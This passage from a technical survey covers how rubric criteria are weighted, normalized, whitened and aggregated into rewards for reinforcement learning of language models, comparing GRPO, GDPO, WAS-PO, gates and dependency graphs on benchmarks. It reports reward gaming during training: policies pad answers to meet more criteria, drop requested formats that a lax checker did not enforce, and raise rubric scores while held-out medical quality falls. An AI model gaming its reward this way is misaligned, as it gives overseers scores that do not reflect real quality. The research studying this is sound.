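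Giving responses with equal totals the same advantage isn't necessarily a fault, since they are equally good if the weights are right. Normalizing each criterion separately can also favor the wrong response. In the group of four responses to the feverish baby's parent, A and B each have an advantage of −0.17 under GRPO. Standardizing each criterion separately and keeping the stated weights gives A −0.15 and B −0.08 before the batch step, which ranks B higher even though it never mentions a doctor. Three of the four responses meet C3 (fluids) and C5 (reassurance), so those verdicts vary less than the others, and dividing by their smaller standard deviation raises their effective weight.

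GDPO also does not always separate combinations of rewards with equal totals. Liu and colleagues cite a group of three responses in which the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. The standardized scores on the two rewards are opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is still zero.

A better argument for normalizing rewards separately is that their scales can differ. If one reward runs from −3 to 3 and another from 0 to 1, the wider one will usually dominate the sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) showed that GRPO's advantage favours rewards with high variance, so a policy can neglect the others. It reweighted each reward by its variance to prevent this.

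### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA first tested GDPO on tool calling, where the model must call the right software function in the right format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B five times with GDPO and five times with GRPO. Average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of answers in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a 3B model, the gains shrank to 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

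They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3%, but no answers were correctly formatted. This is likely because, without the division, groups that differ in correctness influence training far more than groups that differ only in format.

The second test was mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table shows results on AIME, a hard competition exam:

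| Model | Accuracy before training | With GRPO | With GDPO | Over the length limit, GRPO | Over the length limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made answers on AIME much shorter (before training, 71% to 92% exceeded the length limit) but lowered accuracy, GDPO by less than GRPO. Across the five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It had fewer answers over the limit in all 15.

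With two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points on all four coding benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, its pass rates were almost the same as GRPO's, but it produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

The benefit may be larger when the rewards are continuous. Ye and colleagues, at Apple, trained a model to describe images, with separate rewards for correctness, coverage and quality of language. On a benchmark of correctness and completeness, the untrained model scored 43.3. Normalizing each reward separately during training raised the score to 52.0, while training on the plain sum lowered it to 38.0. The plain sum used equal weights, and better-chosen weights might have narrowed the gap. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on a checklist reward and a preference reward together. The two rewards improved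 by 10.5% and 3.5% respectively, whereas training on either alone made the other worse.

### Changing the weights may still do little

If separate normalization made weights work as intended, lowering the weight on length should let more answers exceed the length limit. Liu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under GDPO and 0.4 under GRPO. It clearly rose only at 0.25.

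They attribute this to shortening an answer being much easier than solving a hard problem, so the policy learns to shorten first at almost any weight. In the 1.5B run, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. With GRPO, the length weight also makes no difference on hard questions where every response in the group is wrong, because only the length score varies.

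Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, although 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit. Lowering the weight on this conditional reward also loosened the limit steadily, as a developer would expect.

Ye and colleagues varied the weight on correctness and held the other two weights at 0.3. Raising the correctness weight from 0 to 0.1 increased the correctness and completeness score from 41.2 to 50.8. Weights from 0.2 to 0.4 gave scores between 52.0 and 52.8. In both studies, whether a reward was present mattered more than its exact weight.

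### Quality dimensions that fall while the total rises

GDPO's experiments used two or three rewards, but a rubric may have 20 or 30 criteria, many of them about the same thing. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) therefore normalizes groups of criteria instead of individual ones.

They first used a language model to sort the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. When they trained Qwen3-4B on the ordinary weighted sum, the total kept rising, but the score for communication style stagnated. Criteria for conciseness made up a third of that dimension's weight, and their scores fell steadily. The dimensions that improved carried much more weight than those that stagnated or declined. The policy was padding its answers with irrelevant or redundant points to meet more criteria.

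To correct this, they calculate a score *r<sub>d</sub>* for each dimension *d*, which is the weighted share of its criteria that the response meets. They standardize that score within the group and average the results with equal weights:

$$R_j=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{r_{dj}-\text{mean}(r_{d})}{\text{std}(r_{d})}$$

Here *D* is the number of dimensions the prompt's rubric covers, usually two to five. Finally, standardizing *R* within the group gives the advantage. A dimension with twelve criteria now counts no more than a dimension with one.

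They trained for 600 steps in each of three fields, with 6,400 prompts per field, and averaged the test scores over steps 400 to 600, when gaming tends to appear. One comparison method was Rubric Dropout, which drops criteria at random during training:

| Benchmark | Field | Weighted sum | Rubric Dropout (better setting) | Normalized dimensions | Gain over weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
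| Arena-Hard v2.0 | Chat | 67.41 | 69.54 | 72.46 | +5.05 |
| ResearchQA | Science | 79.56 | 81.76 | 83.16 | +3.60 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 40.71 | 44.95 | 49.70 | +8.99 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 53.76 | 55.54 | 55.68 | +1.92 |

Medicine gained least, and Xia and colleagues point out that its rubrics already spread their weight most evenly across the dimensions, so equal weighting had less to correct. This explanation is plausible but largely untested, since there are only three fields. The largest gain is on GPQA Diamond, the smallest benchmark, which has only 198 questions.

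The total rubric reward rose about as fast as under the weighted sum, so slower training alone does not explain the better test scores. Answers still grew longer during training, but they were shorter than under the weighted sum. Their average length on Arena-Hard rose from 3,279 at step 400 to 4,496 at step 600, compared with a rise from 3,744 to 5,180 under the weighted sum.

Averaging the raw dimension scores with equal weights and no normalization gave 64.76 on Arena-Hard, 2.65 points below the ordinary weighted sum. A dimension with one criterion can only score 0 or 1, while the average of ten criteria changes in steps of 0.1. If half the responses meet each criterion and the criteria are uncorrelated, the single-criterion dimension has ten times the variance of the ten-criterion one, so it dominates the total.

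Equal weighting also removes any priority between dimensions, which would be dangerous for the fever rubric. Suppose its dimensions are getting the baby to a doctor, warning signs, care at home and reassurance. In the group of four, response A would get the lowest advantage, −1.23, and B would get +0.56. Even the response that only mentions fluids and reassures the parent would get −0.65. A developer can avoid much of this by weighting the standardized dimension scores by their intended shares. Equal weights are better suited to chat, where no single dimension is supposed to decide the outcome.

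### Correlation as double counting, and whitening as a cure

Standardizing gives two criteria the same variance, but if they usually agree, whatever they share still counts twice in the total. Whitening removes this overlap by replacing the standardized scores with new ones that are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1.

There are many ways to whiten the scores. ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening keeps each new score as close as possible to the original, so the weights still have a recognizable meaning. Cholesky whitening takes the scores in order and keeps only the part of each that can't be predicted from the earlier ones, so the result depends on the order.

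Xia and colleagues used that order to combine a rubric with an ordinary reward model, which overlaps with the rubric. They put the reward model last to keep only what it added to the rubric. This scored 79.58 on Arena-Hard, compared with 78.13 when they added the reward model as another standardized dimension without whitening. The reward model alone scored 77.08, more than any reward based only on the rubric, so most of the improvement over the rubric came from the reward model and about 1.5 points came from whitening.

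*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses whitening to set the weights of the criteria. In this method, a language model writes criteria from eight sample responses and splits any criterion that more than two of the responses meet. The method discards criteria that overlap or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. On one benchmark, this process increased the average rubric from about seven criteria to about 20. Criteria that come from splitting others are likely to be correlated.

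Their argument for the weights begins with the chance that the rubric picks the worse of two responses. Let μ<sub>*k*</sub> be the edge of criterion *k*, meaning how strongly its verdict tends to favour the better response, and let **Σ** be the covariance of the criteria's errors. Under some assumptions about those errors,

$$P(\text{wrong choice})\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol\mu)^2}{2\,\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}\right)$$

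The numerator rewards weight on informative criteria, and the denominator penalizes weight on criteria that make the same mistakes. The best weights depend on **μ**, which nobody knows without correct labels. The method therefore assumes that, after whitening, every edge is positive or zero and no criterion is known to be more informative than another. Equal weights in the whitened space are then the safest choice, which means

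$$\mathbf{w}\propto\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

The table compares these weights with others on the same criteria. JudgeBench and PPE test how often GPT-4o picks the better response when it uses the rubric. The other columns show overall scores for models trained with the rubric as the reward:

| Weights | JudgeBench | PPE | BiGGen Bench, Qwen3-4B | BiGGen Bench, Llama-3.1-8B | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B |
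|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| Assigned by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| Whitened | 73.3 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

Whitened weights scored highest in every column, though their 0.9-point lead over model-assigned weights on JudgeBench amounts to only about three of its 350 pairs. These results are more favourable than those of Qian and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from giving correlated criteria less weight. The methods differ, and 20 criteria produced by repeated splitting probably have more overlap to remove.

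Shen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that model-assigned weights can work well when one criterion clearly dominates and the model can identify it. The fever rubric is such a case, and whitened weights would not reflect the medical reason for putting C1 first.

Whitening also needs reliable estimates of the correlations between criteria. Twenty criteria have 190 pairs, and a covariance matrix estimated from only eight responses has no inverse. The same happens in the fever example, where C2 and C4 have identical verdicts in all four responses. A developer would need many more responses to each prompt, or a way to stabilize the estimate.

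### When whitening reverses a reward

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work out what correlation does to the weights in GDPO's kind of sum. Let **A** be a response's standardized scores, **Σ** their correlation matrix and **z** the scores after ZCA whitening. Then

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{A}=(\boldsymbol\Sigma^{1/2}\mathbf{w})^\top\mathbf{z}$$

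A developer who chooses weights **w** is therefore applying weights **Σ**<sup>1/2</sup>**w** to the uncorrelated parts. For example, if two rewards have weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the effective weights are 1.12 and 0.89, which changes the ratio from 2:1 to 5:4.

Their method, WAS-PO, whitens the scores before adding them, so the chosen weights apply to the whitened scores **z**. This is the same as giving the original scores weights of **Σ**<sup>−1/2</sup>**w**. In the example, those weights are 1.12 and 0, so the second reward has no effect. At any higher correlation, its weight is negative, and training pushes the policy to lower that reward.

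The general condition is simple. If the weights are *a* and *b*, with *a* > *b* > 0, and the correlation is ρ, the lighter reward's weight is negative when

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}<\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

$$\rho>\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

Equal weights never lead to a reversal, but very unequal ones easily do. If a rubric had only C1 and C3, with weights of 5 and 1, a correlation above 0.38 would be enough to make training discourage any mention of fluids. The same difficulty arose in the inverse problem, where the intended influences required negative weights.

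The weight on format became negative when Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward with a weight of 1, and a correct answer in the requested format earned another with a weight of 0.3. Because the format reward required a correct answer, the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98 early in training, far above the threshold of 0.55. At that correlation, the whitened weights are 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy kept rising.

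The policy could drop the format without losing credit for correct answers, because the answer checker accepted the last number in the response if it found no formatted answer. As formatted answers became rarer, the correlation fell below the threshold, to about 0.41 by step 50. But WAS-PO used a slow-moving average of past correlations, so the weight stayed negative after the correlation had fallen.

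On tool calling, WAS-PO did not reverse any reward so visibly, but its benefits were limited to the training reward:

| Number of rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

The training reward is the weighted average over the whole run, and held-out accuracy is measured on prompts outside the training set. With three rewards, WAS-PO had the higher training reward in all seven paired runs, but its held-out accuracy was no better. With four, its accuracy was three points lower in the two runs that Olaleye and colleagues evaluated, and plain GRPO did as well as GDPO. WAS-PO also standardizes over the batch instead of the group, and they did not test that change separately from whitening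 with three or four rewards. They do not recommend the method for improving held-out accuracy.

They advise merging near-duplicate criteria or leaving them unwhitened. Unlike whitening, merging doesn't require estimating the correlations and cannot produce a negative weight.

### When to leave the scales alone

Whether correlation needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if a weight applies to the reward itself, correlation needs no correction, and summing before normalizing, as GRPO does, preserves the weight. A rubric author who decides that seeking care is worth five times as much as mentioning fluids has chosen weights of this kind. The two criteria may be correlated in practice, but sending the baby to a doctor and giving fluids are still separate benefits. Whitening makes sense only if the overlap is a flaw in the rubric, as when two criteria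 reward the same sentence.

Small variance is also a poor reason to enlarge a score if the differences are mostly noise. Fan and colleagues found that equalizing the judge's reward gains made rankings worse. GDPO can have a similar problem with continuous rewards. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among responses that earned it. When all four responses in a group earned it, GDPO stretched those small differences to the same variance as any other reward. Setting a minimum standard deviation would limit this. With yes-or-no verdicts and four responses per group, the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four verdicts agree, so separate normalization barely changes the weights.

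Separate normalization also calls for caution when one reward should dominate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, records four attempts to use GDPO or variants of it, none of which beat a simpler baseline. Normalizing five rewards separately diluted the signal for correctness, and its lesson was to grant the lesser rewards only when the answer is correct. One attempt was unstable and another ran out of memory, so normalization did not cause all the failures.

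Rescaling is most useful when the rewards have different units or ranges, or when the number of criteria in a dimension is an arbitrary result of how someone wrote the rubric. A developer who rescales should repeat the earlier check on exchange rates with *w<sub>i</sub>*/σ<sub>*i*</sub> in place of *w<sub>i</sub>*, where σ<sub>*i*</sub> is the standard deviation of the verdicts in a typical group. In the group of four, C1 has a rescaled weight of 10 and the other criteria together have 10.6, which is why B overtook A. Raising C1's stated weight from 5 to 6 would rank A above B again. The pass rates change as the policy learns, so a weight that is high enough at the start of training may later be too low.

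## Choosing the rule that combines the criteria

Adding up the verdicts lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, even if the developer changes the weights or rescales the verdicts. A developer who doesn't want advice about fluids and thermometers to make up for not mentioning a doctor can also change the rule that combines the verdicts.

Rules differ in how far a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) call a rule fully compensatory if gains on other indicators can offset a shortfall at a fixed rate, as in a weighted sum. Under a partially compensatory rule, each further drop in an indicator takes a larger gain elsewhere to offset. Under a non-compensatory rule, the weakest indicator caps the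 score, however much the others improve.

One formula, the generalised mean, covers the whole range. If the weights add up to 1 and each indicator *x<sub>j</sub>* runs from 0 to 1, it is

$$M_p=\Big(\sum_j w_j\,x_j^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest indicator. The amount of indicator *k* needed to replace a small loss of indicator *j* is

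$$\frac{w_j}{w_k}\left(\frac{x_k}{x_j}\right)^{1-p}$$

which is constant at *p* = 1 and rises as *x<sub>j</sub>* falls when *p* is below 1.

The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. With equal weights, both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the low scores from 1 to 2 lifts the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while adding a point to one of the second country's scores lifts it by only 4%. The geometric mean therefore gives a government more reason to work on its weakest areas.

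### Why the usual remedies do little for yes-or-no verdicts

A geometric mean of yes-or-no verdicts is 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so A and B both score 0 in the fever example. If the policy meets each of the five criteria half the time, independently of the others, only one response in 32 meets them all. About 78% of groups of eight would then contain no such response, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

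Milder settings of *p* don't help either. For any positive *p*, raising 0 or 1 to the power *p* leaves it unchanged, so the generalised mean is just the weighted sum *s* raised to the power 1/*p*. This changes the spacing between scores but not their order, so A and B still tie. Replacing each 0 with a small number such as 0.1 gives a geometric mean of 0.1<sup>1−*s*</sup>, which also rises with *s*, and A and B both score 0.32.

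Generalised means are more useful when the inputs are graded, like the three parts of the Human Development Index. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on these parts has the same average as one that scores 0.7 on all three, but its geometric mean, which the index has used since 2010, is only 0.62. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls the switch arguably the most significant measurement innovation of the 2010 report. Rodríguez defended the switch by arguing that the less people have of something, the more they benefit from an improvement in it.

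Ravallion agreed that treating the parts as perfect substitutes had been a dubious feature, but showed that the new formula, with the data held fixed, considerably lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. A formula that limits compensation still implies exchange rates between the parts, but those rates depend on the starting point, which is why the new formula put a very low monetary value on a year of life in Zimbabwe.

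Munda (2012), in *Choosing Aggregation Rules for Composite Indicators*, argues that consistency requires a non-compensatory rule if the weights are supposed to express importance or if the value of one indicator depends on another. The method Munda contributed to the OECD handbook, which goes back to the eighteenth-century voting theorist Condorcet, treats each indicator as a voter whose number of votes is its weight. For every pair of countries, each country receives the weights of the indicators on which it does better, regardless of the margin, plus half the weight of any ties. The final ranking is the one with the most total support across all the pairs.

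The choice of rule can greatly change the ranking. In the handbook's equal-weight example with 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth under a weighted sum, ninth under Condorcet's method and 16th under a geometric mean. *Aggregating the Human Development Index* also found substantial changes in rank when it applied the Condorcet approach to that index.

However, ignoring the size of differences can hide a serious failure. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues invented a data set of ten countries, one of which had the worst result on both environmental indicators. The Kemeny-Young version of Condorcet's method ranked that country sixth because it beat many others on the three social indicators. Most methods that use the size of differences ranked it ninth or tenth.

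For a yes-or-no rubric, Condorcet's method gives exactly the same order as the weighted sum. Suppose the weights add up to 1. Response A's votes against response B are then

$$e_{AB}=\frac12+\frac{s_A-s_B}{2}$$

where *s<sub>A</sub>* and *s<sub>B</sub>* are the weighted sums. This is because a verdict can differ only by a whole point, so a criterion's votes and its points are the same thing. A and B tie again, with half the votes each. Putting A ahead of B, without changing the weights, takes a rule that treats seeking care differently from the other criteria.

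### Gates, groups and dependencies

The simplest such rule is a gate, which cancels all credit when a response fails a chosen criterion. With a gate on C1, the reward is

$$R=s_1\cdot\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Another option is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. A dependency graph is more selective, reducing the credit for one criterion when the response fails another that it depends on. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a graph. If reassurance depends strongly on seeking care, a response that reassures the parent without mentioning a doctor keeps only 20% of the credit for reassurance.

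The table applies each rule to the four responses from the first section:

| Rule | A: doctor only | B: everything but the doctor | Meets all five | Fluids and reassurance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gate on C1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Groups: C1 with C2, and C3 to C5 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Graph: C5 depends on C1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

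The gate separates A from B most clearly. Under GRPO, A's advantage rises from −0.17 to +0.30, while B's falls to −0.90. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise index builders to give a country that fails a threshold the lowest score rather than exclude it from the ranking, since exclusion would encourage countries to fail on purpose. In training, a response that fails the gate should likewise stay in its group with a reward of 0, because GRPO would not discourage a response that the developer left out.

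A gate also removes information. When the policy mentions a doctor in only 2% of its responses, the 85% of groups that give no signal on C1 now give no signal on any criterion. A softer gate, which multiplies the score by 0.2 instead of 0, avoids this. But when every response in a group fails C1, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the multiplication, so the advantages are the same as under the plain sum and training encourages answers like B just as strongly.

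Grouping makes the fever rubric worse. A loses its credit for sending the baby to a doctor because it doesn't also list the warning signs, and B now wins. If each group gets the total weight of its members, no grouping of these five criteria puts A ahead. When C1 is in a group by itself, A scores 0.5 and B scores at least as much. A scores 0 in every other grouping.

Grouping is therefore a weighting decision, and its effects depend on what the policy can already do. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that a response meets criterion *i*, and suppose the criteria are independent. A small increase in *p<sub>i</sub>* raises the expected reward at a rate of

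$$\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\in k,\ j\neq i}p_j$$

where *W<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of its group *k* and *W* is the total weight. Suppose the policy mentions a doctor 2% of the time and meets the other criteria half the time. The rate for warning signs falls from 0.2 under the weighted sum to 0.014, since a list earns nothing unless the response also mentions a doctor. For fluids it falls only from 0.1 to 0.075. Fluids now pay more than five times as much as warning signs, although their stated weight is half as large.

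Index builders usually let indicators compensate for one another within a group and limit compensation between groups. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend allowing compensation between indicators that are close substitutes and limiting it between unlike dimensions. The European Skills Index, for example, uses an ordinary average within each dimension and a geometric mean across them, according to *Step 6* (2018), training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The reverse, requiring every criterion within a group and then adding the groups, makes sense only if the criteria in each group are useless without one another.

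### What changing the rule did in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested several of these rules on medical questions. In its own method, ProRubric, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. The judge then gives one yes-or-no verdict per group.

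One training rubric, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, had 32 criteria. ProRubric turned them into four groups, for recognizing the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). Success in some groups can still make up for failure in another, so an answer that fails to recognize the emergency but satisfies the other three groups scores 174/233, or about 0.75.

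The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps under each reward, and did so three times. The table shows their HealthBench results on the physicians' held-out criteria and on the detailed rubrics (the rubric score):

| Reward | Held-out criteria | Rubric score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| *Same rule, other changes* | | | |
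| Critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| *Same criteria, other rules* | | | |
| Grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| *Criteria rewritten as well* | | | |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
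| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised both the rubric score and the score on the held-out criteria, the latter by 8.9 points. Implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one overall rating, did about as well as ProRubric. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the weighted sum scored 29.5 on the held-out criteria, ProRubric 45.8 and the overall rating 47.6.

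The version with partial credit gave each group a score from 0 to 3 and did almost as well as the all-or-nothing version, so the improvement doesn't depend on requiring every criterion to be met. None of the successful rules scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

In a repeat of the experiment, the held-out result fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps under the weighted sum. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but fell to 35.3 by the end of training.

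### Other explanations for the fall

Length alone explains little of the loss, since halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one point. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 recovered most of the loss, but lost about two thirds of the gain in the rubric score. The new rule, ProRubric, worked well with a weaker penalty of β = 0.01, reaching 48.0 on the held-out criteria and 30.5 on the rubric score, with answers of about 4,900 characters. The weighted sum needed the stronger penalty to reach a similar held-out result, and its rubric score was two points lower.

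To check the training data, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on answers that each scored highest of six on a rubric. This raised the held-out result to 66.3, above the untrained model, with a HealthBench rubric score about level with ProRubric's. Picking the best of six answers optimizes the rubric score much less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning does, so the result is consistent with the harm coming from optimizing the sum. Fine-tuning also looks like a serious alternative for medical advice, although it lowered the score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered it.

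A different judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order. It gave 14.4 to the model trained with the weighted sum, 22.4 to the one trained with grouped criteria and 20.3 to the one trained with ProRubric, compared with 33.7 for the untrained model. Grouping therefore still beat the weighted sum under this judge, but ProRubric no longer beat grouping with the original wording. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though it did worse on complex answers.

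The reweighting experiment is less conclusive. It tripled the weights of critical criteria (13.5% of all criteria), set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized needless tests. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended up with about 38% of the positive weight, so the others together could still outweigh them. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate change in weights didn't help, but not what would happen if the critical criteria outweighed all the others combined.

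The results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* only partly support its conclusion that the weighted sum, rather than the medical criteria, caused the 28-point loss. Every new rule recovered less than two fifths of that loss. The paper attributes the rest to compensation between ProRubric's groups, but the version with a single group had no group scores to add together and still reached only 36.9.

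Missing criteria probably explain some of the rest. The researchers also added one general criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. With the weighted sum, this raised the held-out result from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, it raised the result from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers leave this criterion out of their method because it closely overlaps with the held-out criteria, and that overlap accounts for part of the gain. Even so, ProRubric and the general criterion did better together than either did alone, which suggests that missing criteria and compensation both contribute.

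### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained models in other fields and graded them on four general criteria. These asked whether an answer deals with the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material and distinguishes supported claims from uncertain ones. The changes from the untrained model were:

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
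|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved even under the weighted sum, and the researchers don't know why. In science, grouping the original wording or asking for one overall rating recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. They suggest that science criteria often require a full derivation, so asking for one verdict on several of them overloads the judge. The science rubrics also had fewer criteria, 7.5 on average, some with negative weights, while those for the other fields had 27 to 32 positive ones. With only four fields, the effect of the subject can't be separated from the effects of the number of criteria and the sign of their weights.

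Letting strength on one criterion compensate for weakness on another can also be appropriate. An overview of the scientific literature that leaves out one method but describes five others may still be useful, so partial credit suits it. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of that literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. Across seven benchmarks, however, ProRubric's average was higher than the weighted sum's, by 1.3 points with the smaller model and 1.8 with the larger one.

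### Credit for criteria that depend on others

Lv and colleagues describe a narrower fault they call false credit propagation. A response may earn points for using evidence when the facts it cites are wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer when it gave no medical advice. In both cases the verdict on the criterion is correct, but the criterion shouldn't have counted toward the score.

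In their method, a language model reads each rubric before training and draws arrows from each criterion to those that depend on it. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is now the judge's score for criterion *i*, from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is

$$q_i=p_i\prod_{j\to i}\big[q_j+(1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big]$$

The product covers every criterion *j* that *i* depends on, and λ is the share of *i*'s credit that remains if *j* fails. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if *i* doesn't apply without *j*. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with *q<sub>i</sub>* in place of *p<sub>i</sub>*. The dependencies have no effect if every λ is 1. If every λ is 0 and the verdicts are yes or no, each dependency becomes a gate, so *i* earns no credit when *j* fails.

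They trained two models with GRPO, three times for each rule, and averaged the scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Gates on every dependency | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Dependency graph with partial credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The gates did worse than the plain sum, even though they used the same graph. The HealthBench rubrics averaged about 11 criteria and 11 arrows, so the gates affected much of each rubric. On 300 human-labelled cases, the gates kept only 23% of the deserved credit, compared with 65% for the softer rule. The softer rule also cut undeserved credit from 0.082 to 0.010 of the total positive weight per case.

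The graph's benefit depended on its arrows being correct. On the medical benchmark, the correct graph gave 62.9 and the weighted sum 56.7, while a graph with randomly rearranged arrows gave 55.8. Much of the benefit is available without a graph, though. When Lv and colleagues wrote the conditions into the text of the criteria and kept the weighted sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the graph. In the fever rubric, this approach would change C5 to "reassures the parent and says to seek medical care now". B would then score 0.4 under the same weighted sum and lose to A.

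These benchmarks also grade answers against rubrics, so they don't measure whether the policy improved on qualities that the rubrics omit. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the graph-trained model's answer in 73% of the pairs where they had a preference, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric rather than whether the facts were right. Lv and colleagues also checked 180 arrows by hand and found 92% valid, but didn't measure how many dependencies the graphs missed.

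### What stricter rules cost

Strict rules give the policy less to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses received identical rewards, so GRPO had no differences to learn from in those groups. The final rubric score was 1.5 points lower than with several groups of criteria. In the fever example, if the policy meets each criterion half the time, a single group of criteria leaves 78% of groups of eight responses without a signal. Splitting the criteria into two groups, one with C1 and C2 and the other with C3 to C5, lowers that to about 3%.

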